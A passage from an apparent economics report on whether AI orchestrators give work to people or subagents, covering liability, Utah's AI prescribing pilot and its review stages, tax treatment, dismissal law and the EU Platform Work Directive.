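The bike firm initially bears the $220 cost of the minimum share. If its rivals follow the same rule, it can probably pass some of the cost on to customers. If they don't, it may lose sales or press the lawyer to charge less. The lawyer would have to cut her fee from $24 to $13 to close the $11 gap herself. A government that wanted to preserve the work could pay the $11 instead.

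The main argument for paying for human work is that it has benefits the firm doesn't count, such as a supply of experienced lawyers for later clients. Reserving a minimum share of work for people can also correct an orchestrator that underrates them, as trial tasks can.

Owners may also simply want people to have good work. In Collins and colleagues' experiment, human managers gave up some accuracy for an employee's enjoyment.

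The case against reserving a minimum share of work for people is strongest where people do worse work. If a hospital reserved diagnoses for doctors who were less accurate than its AI, the extra errors would harm patients. A minimum share is also a poor way to support someone's income. On a low-risk paragraph, the firm loses $26 by using the lawyer, whose fee is $24. If her income were the only concern, the firm could give her the $24 and let the subagent write the paragraph, and both would be better off.

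An owner who wants to support training or keep expertise available should state that goal and set a budget for it, because a general target for human work could be met with tasks that teach people nothing.

### What a signature is worth

A person may be worth hiring because she can take responsibility for the result. In *Redrawing the AI Map*, Hydari and Muzaffar (2026) distinguish where a user starts and directs work from where responsibility for it lies. An orchestrator makes it cheap to buy work from many suppliers, but the duty to defend the result may stay where it was. They expect this when the work is costly to verify or responsibility for it can't be transferred.

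| Work that outside software can supply | Decision that someone must answer for |
|---|---|
| Drafting clauses and comparing documents | Filing a legal opinion |
| Flagging unusual invoices | Signing off on an audit |
| Scoring a supplier's risk | Approving the supplier |

An audit conclusion without supporting evidence and review has no value to the client, however accurate. Similarly, if an importer accepts the paragraph on Danish road rules only with a lawyer's signature, the subagent's unsigned version is worthless, while the lawyer's is still worth $51. The firm could also have the subagent draft the paragraph for $3 and pay the lawyer $25 to check and sign it. If the result is also right 95 percent of the time, it is worth $67. The signature requirement would then keep the lawyer in paid work, but as an approver rather than a contributor.

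If the lawyer's liability insurance covers the firm's losses from her mistakes, she has to recover the premium through her fee. At a fair premium, the firm pays as much on average as it would have lost. The firm still benefits from the cover if it couldn't survive a large loss, or if the threat of a lawsuit makes her more careful. However, a company that sells agents could offer the same cover.

Hydari and Muzaffar expect certification, warranties and insurance to make more responsibility transferable over time. They give the example of automated investment advice, which developed under the existing rules for registered advisers. They also expect responsibility to become less transferable when failures show that checking was harder than firms had thought. Their argument is theoretical, and their cases illustrate it but don't test it.

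They also identify a problem they call "rule debt". An instruction to an agent, such as "consult the lawyer only on contracts above €10,000", is a company rule about who gets work. If someone writes it in a prompt, it may have no owner, version history or tests. The orchestrator would still follow the old rule even if the lawyer later became much cheaper or the law changed.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

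A pilot in Utah shows how human approval of AI decisions can be reduced. In October 2026, Nolla Health announced that the state had authorised its AI to issue initial prescriptions for acne. Patients answer a questionnaire and scan their faces, and the system produces a treatment plan in 10 to 15 minutes. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes the pilot's three stages.

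| Stage | What physicians do | Reviews per 100 prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Two physicians independently approve each prescription before the patient receives it | 200 |
| Up to 500 patients | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 100 |
| After that | A physician reviews a 10 percent sample each month, plus every escalation and side effect | 10, plus those cases |

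To move to the next stage, Nolla needs written approval from the state, at least 95 percent agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events. The last condition is a weak test early on, because if one patient in 200 had a serious reaction, there would still be a 61 percent chance of seeing none among the first 100 patients.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), which lasts 12 months from launch, makes Nolla fully responsible for monitoring and operating the service. Nolla's terms of service may not limit its legal liability for harm caused by the AI's outputs. A patient can therefore have someone to sue even if no physician saw the prescription.

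Human approval doesn't always decrease as planned. An older Utah pilot, run by the company Doctronic, lets an AI renew existing prescriptions. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* describes a plan in which physicians check the first 250 renewals in each drug class and about 10 percent after that. But *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) reports that a licensed practitioner was still authorising every request in November. The state's medical licensing board had recommended in April that the pilot stop pending further discussion.

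### Whether required review protects contributors

In Nolla's pilot, the AI writes the prescription from the first day, so physicians mostly approve its decisions. The clearest exception is that patients can message a physician, who may then give advice. Suppose an ordinary appointment takes a dermatologist 15 minutes and a review takes three. The initial stage then uses 40 percent as much physician time per patient as an appointment, the next 20 percent, and the last about 2 percent. Physicians as a group may lose less work than these percentages imply, because some patients would never have seen a dermatologist otherwise.

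A stricter rule could preserve more of the approvers' work. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a draft law that Utah officials published on 24 November. The draft defines "meaningful review" as a licensed provider evaluating each output before it reaches the patient, with the power to change or reject it. Checking only a sample or checking afterwards doesn't count, nor does review by someone with too many cases or too little time.

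The later stages of Nolla's pilot wouldn't meet this definition. The draft would still allow such systems under a special agreement with the state, which Nolla already has. But everyone who controls such a system would be open to malpractice claims as a health care provider, and a patient could recover the full amount from any one of them.

Liability can also give an employer a reason to pay for a human contribution. Nonalgorithmic describes an experiment in which 652 adults read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. When no AI was involved, 56 percent sided with the patient, compared with 73 percent when an AI had flagged the bleed. In another study, about 75 percent sided against a radiologist who read the scan only after seeing the AI's flag, compared with 53 percent when the radiologist had also read it before seeing the flag.

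A hospital worried about lawsuits might therefore pay for an independent reading, not just approval of the AI's answer. However, the participants were judging hypothetical cases, and the hospital would have to weigh the legal protection against twice the reading time.

The licence requirement may not last. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) describes a model bill from the Cicero Institute, a policy group, that would let states license companies to provide care through AI, even without a human supervising each case. If a state didn't decide within 90 days, the company would receive a provisional licence based on its own sworn statement. Earlier versions failed in Idaho and Iowa. If a version passed, a firm would no longer need to hire a doctor just for the licence.

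Required review therefore mainly protects approvers, the scarce human role in Catalini and colleagues' model, and only while the law requires a human reviewer. To protect contributors, a legislature would have to require work they produce, such as a human reading of the scan before the AI's result appears.

### Taxes on people and software

Taxes can make people more expensive relative to machines. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo estimated that the United States taxed labour at an effective rate of roughly 25 to 34 percent. After the 2017 tax reform, the rate on equipment and software was only about 5 percent, largely because firms could write off these investments quickly. The gap leads firms to automate some tasks for which a person is slightly better value before tax. The economists calculated that moving from the tax system of the 2010s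 to the best rates in their model would raise employment by about 4 percent.

Later evidence from factories complicates this argument. *Capital Investment and Labor Demand* (Curtis, Garrett and colleagues, 2021) studied a US tax break that let manufacturers write off equipment faster. Plants that benefited more bought more equipment and employed more people, because lower costs led them to expand and they needed production workers to use the machines. An orchestrator's subagents may replace people more directly than factory equipment does, so the result may not apply to orchestrators.

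The bike firm also rents its subagents instead of buying computers. It can normally deduct the rental fees as a business expense, just as it deducts the lawyer's fees. The tax advantage goes mainly to the company that buys the servers, which may pass some of it on through lower prices.

In the $100 example, cutting taxes on the lawyer would favour her more than taxing the subagent would. Suppose taxes and social contributions make up $6 of her $24 fee. If the government removed them and she lowered her fee by the full $6, she would be the better choice whenever an undetected mistake cost more than about $133 extra, down from $173. A 50 percent tax on the subagent would raise its cost by only $1.50 and lower the threshold to about $163. As computing gets cheaper, a percentage tax on it has even less effect on who gets the work, though it could still raise money for training or wage subsidies.

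### Dismissal law and temporary workers

Employers also have duties that a client who rents a subagent doesn't, such as giving notice and paying for sick leave. David Autor's *Outsourcing at Will* (2003) shows that such duties can change whom firms hire. American employers could traditionally dismiss workers for any reason or none. From the 1970s, courts in 46 states adopted exceptions to this rule, which made it riskier for firms to dismiss their own staff. A firm could avoid much of this risk by hiring through a temporary-help agency, which was the workers' legal employer.

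Autor compared states before and after their courts changed the law. One exception to at-will employment had a clear effect on temporary work. It allowed courts to find an implied promise of job security, for instance in a staff handbook. Autor estimates that the legal changes explain about 20 percent of the growth in temporary-help employment between 1973 and 1995 and account for around 500,000 additional outsourced workers in 2000.

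This is strong evidence that employment duties can change which work firms give to their own employees, because the states changed their laws at different times. The evidence about AI is weaker because, as in trucking, the change affected who employed people but not necessarily the number of jobs. An orchestrator can avoid the same duties by using a subagent, and then no agency gains the work that an employee loses.

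*Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) discusses the use of subcontractors by German food delivery companies and favours banning it. The upper house of Germany's parliament has also suggested requiring platforms to employ their workers directly. Such a rule would stop a platform from avoiding duties by employing its riders through another company, but it wouldn't stop an orchestrator from replacing an interviewer with a voice agent.

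### The EU's rules for platform work

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, adopted in October 2024, covers people who get work through apps and websites. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) estimates that there are about 43 million of them. Under the directive's central rule, as explained in *Zero for 27* (Thoughts of European, 2026), if the facts show that a platform directs and controls the work, the law presumes that the worker is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise.

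The directive also regulates software that manages people. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (2026) lists workers' rights to receive information about automated systems, have a human review significant decisions, and contest decisions about working conditions. Platforms may not process data about a worker's emotional state or private conversations, or collect personal data while she is neither working nor offering to work. Only a human may decide to suspend or close her account.

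These rules would limit an orchestrator on the platforms they cover. It could check the interviewer's notes but not analyse her voice for signs of stress. It could flag repeated bad work, but a person would have to decide whether to remove her. These limits don't apply to a subagent, which the orchestrator can observe constantly and stop using at once.

It is less clear whether the directive would cover an orchestrator that hires a freelancer directly. The directive applies to platforms that organise people's work as an essential part of their service and use automated monitoring or decision systems. A marketplace where agents assign and manage jobs might qualify, but a bike firm that commissions one afternoon of interviews probably wouldn't. The presumption of employment also gives platforms a reason to judge finished work instead of directing each step, because close control makes workers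 more likely to be classed as employees.

Most of these protections aren't yet in national law. Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*, reports that the other 23 member states missed the 2 December 2026 deadline. Simet and Bacciarelli had counted Italy, Slovakia and Estonia the day before. The fourth is probably Lithuania, which is tagged with those three in Haász (2026), *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*. Denmark, where the interviewer works, isn't among them. Stawiska also reports that unions warn some governments plan to weaken existing labour laws. It is therefore too early to measure how the directive affects how much work platforms give to people.

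### When protection costs a worker the job

Better terms for workers don't always reduce hiring. Suppose the photograph of the shop window in Aarhus is worth $25 to the bike firm and costs it $15. A rule on accident insurance and unpaid waiting time raises that cost to $20. If only a person can take the photograph, the firm still gains $5 by hiring someone, so the worker keeps the job on better terms.

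Now suppose a subagent can find similar information in customers' online photos, for a net value of $7. The firm would still hire the worker at $15, because it would gain $10, which is more than $7. At $20 it would gain only $5, so it chooses the subagent. The same protection now keeps her from getting the job, because the firm has a close substitute.

Protection can also make her work more valuable. If better terms attracted more reliable workers and the photograph became worth $28, the firm would gain $8 by hiring one even at $20, and would choose her over the subagent. Whether this happens depends on the job, because a client benefits more from a reliable worker when mistakes are expensive than when the job is to hold up a sign.

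Governments can also choose who pays for the protection. If taxpayers covered the extra $5 through public insurance, the firm's cost would stay at $15 and the worker would keep both the job and the better terms. If the law instead makes each client pay, people are most likely to lose work in tasks that subagents already do almost as well.
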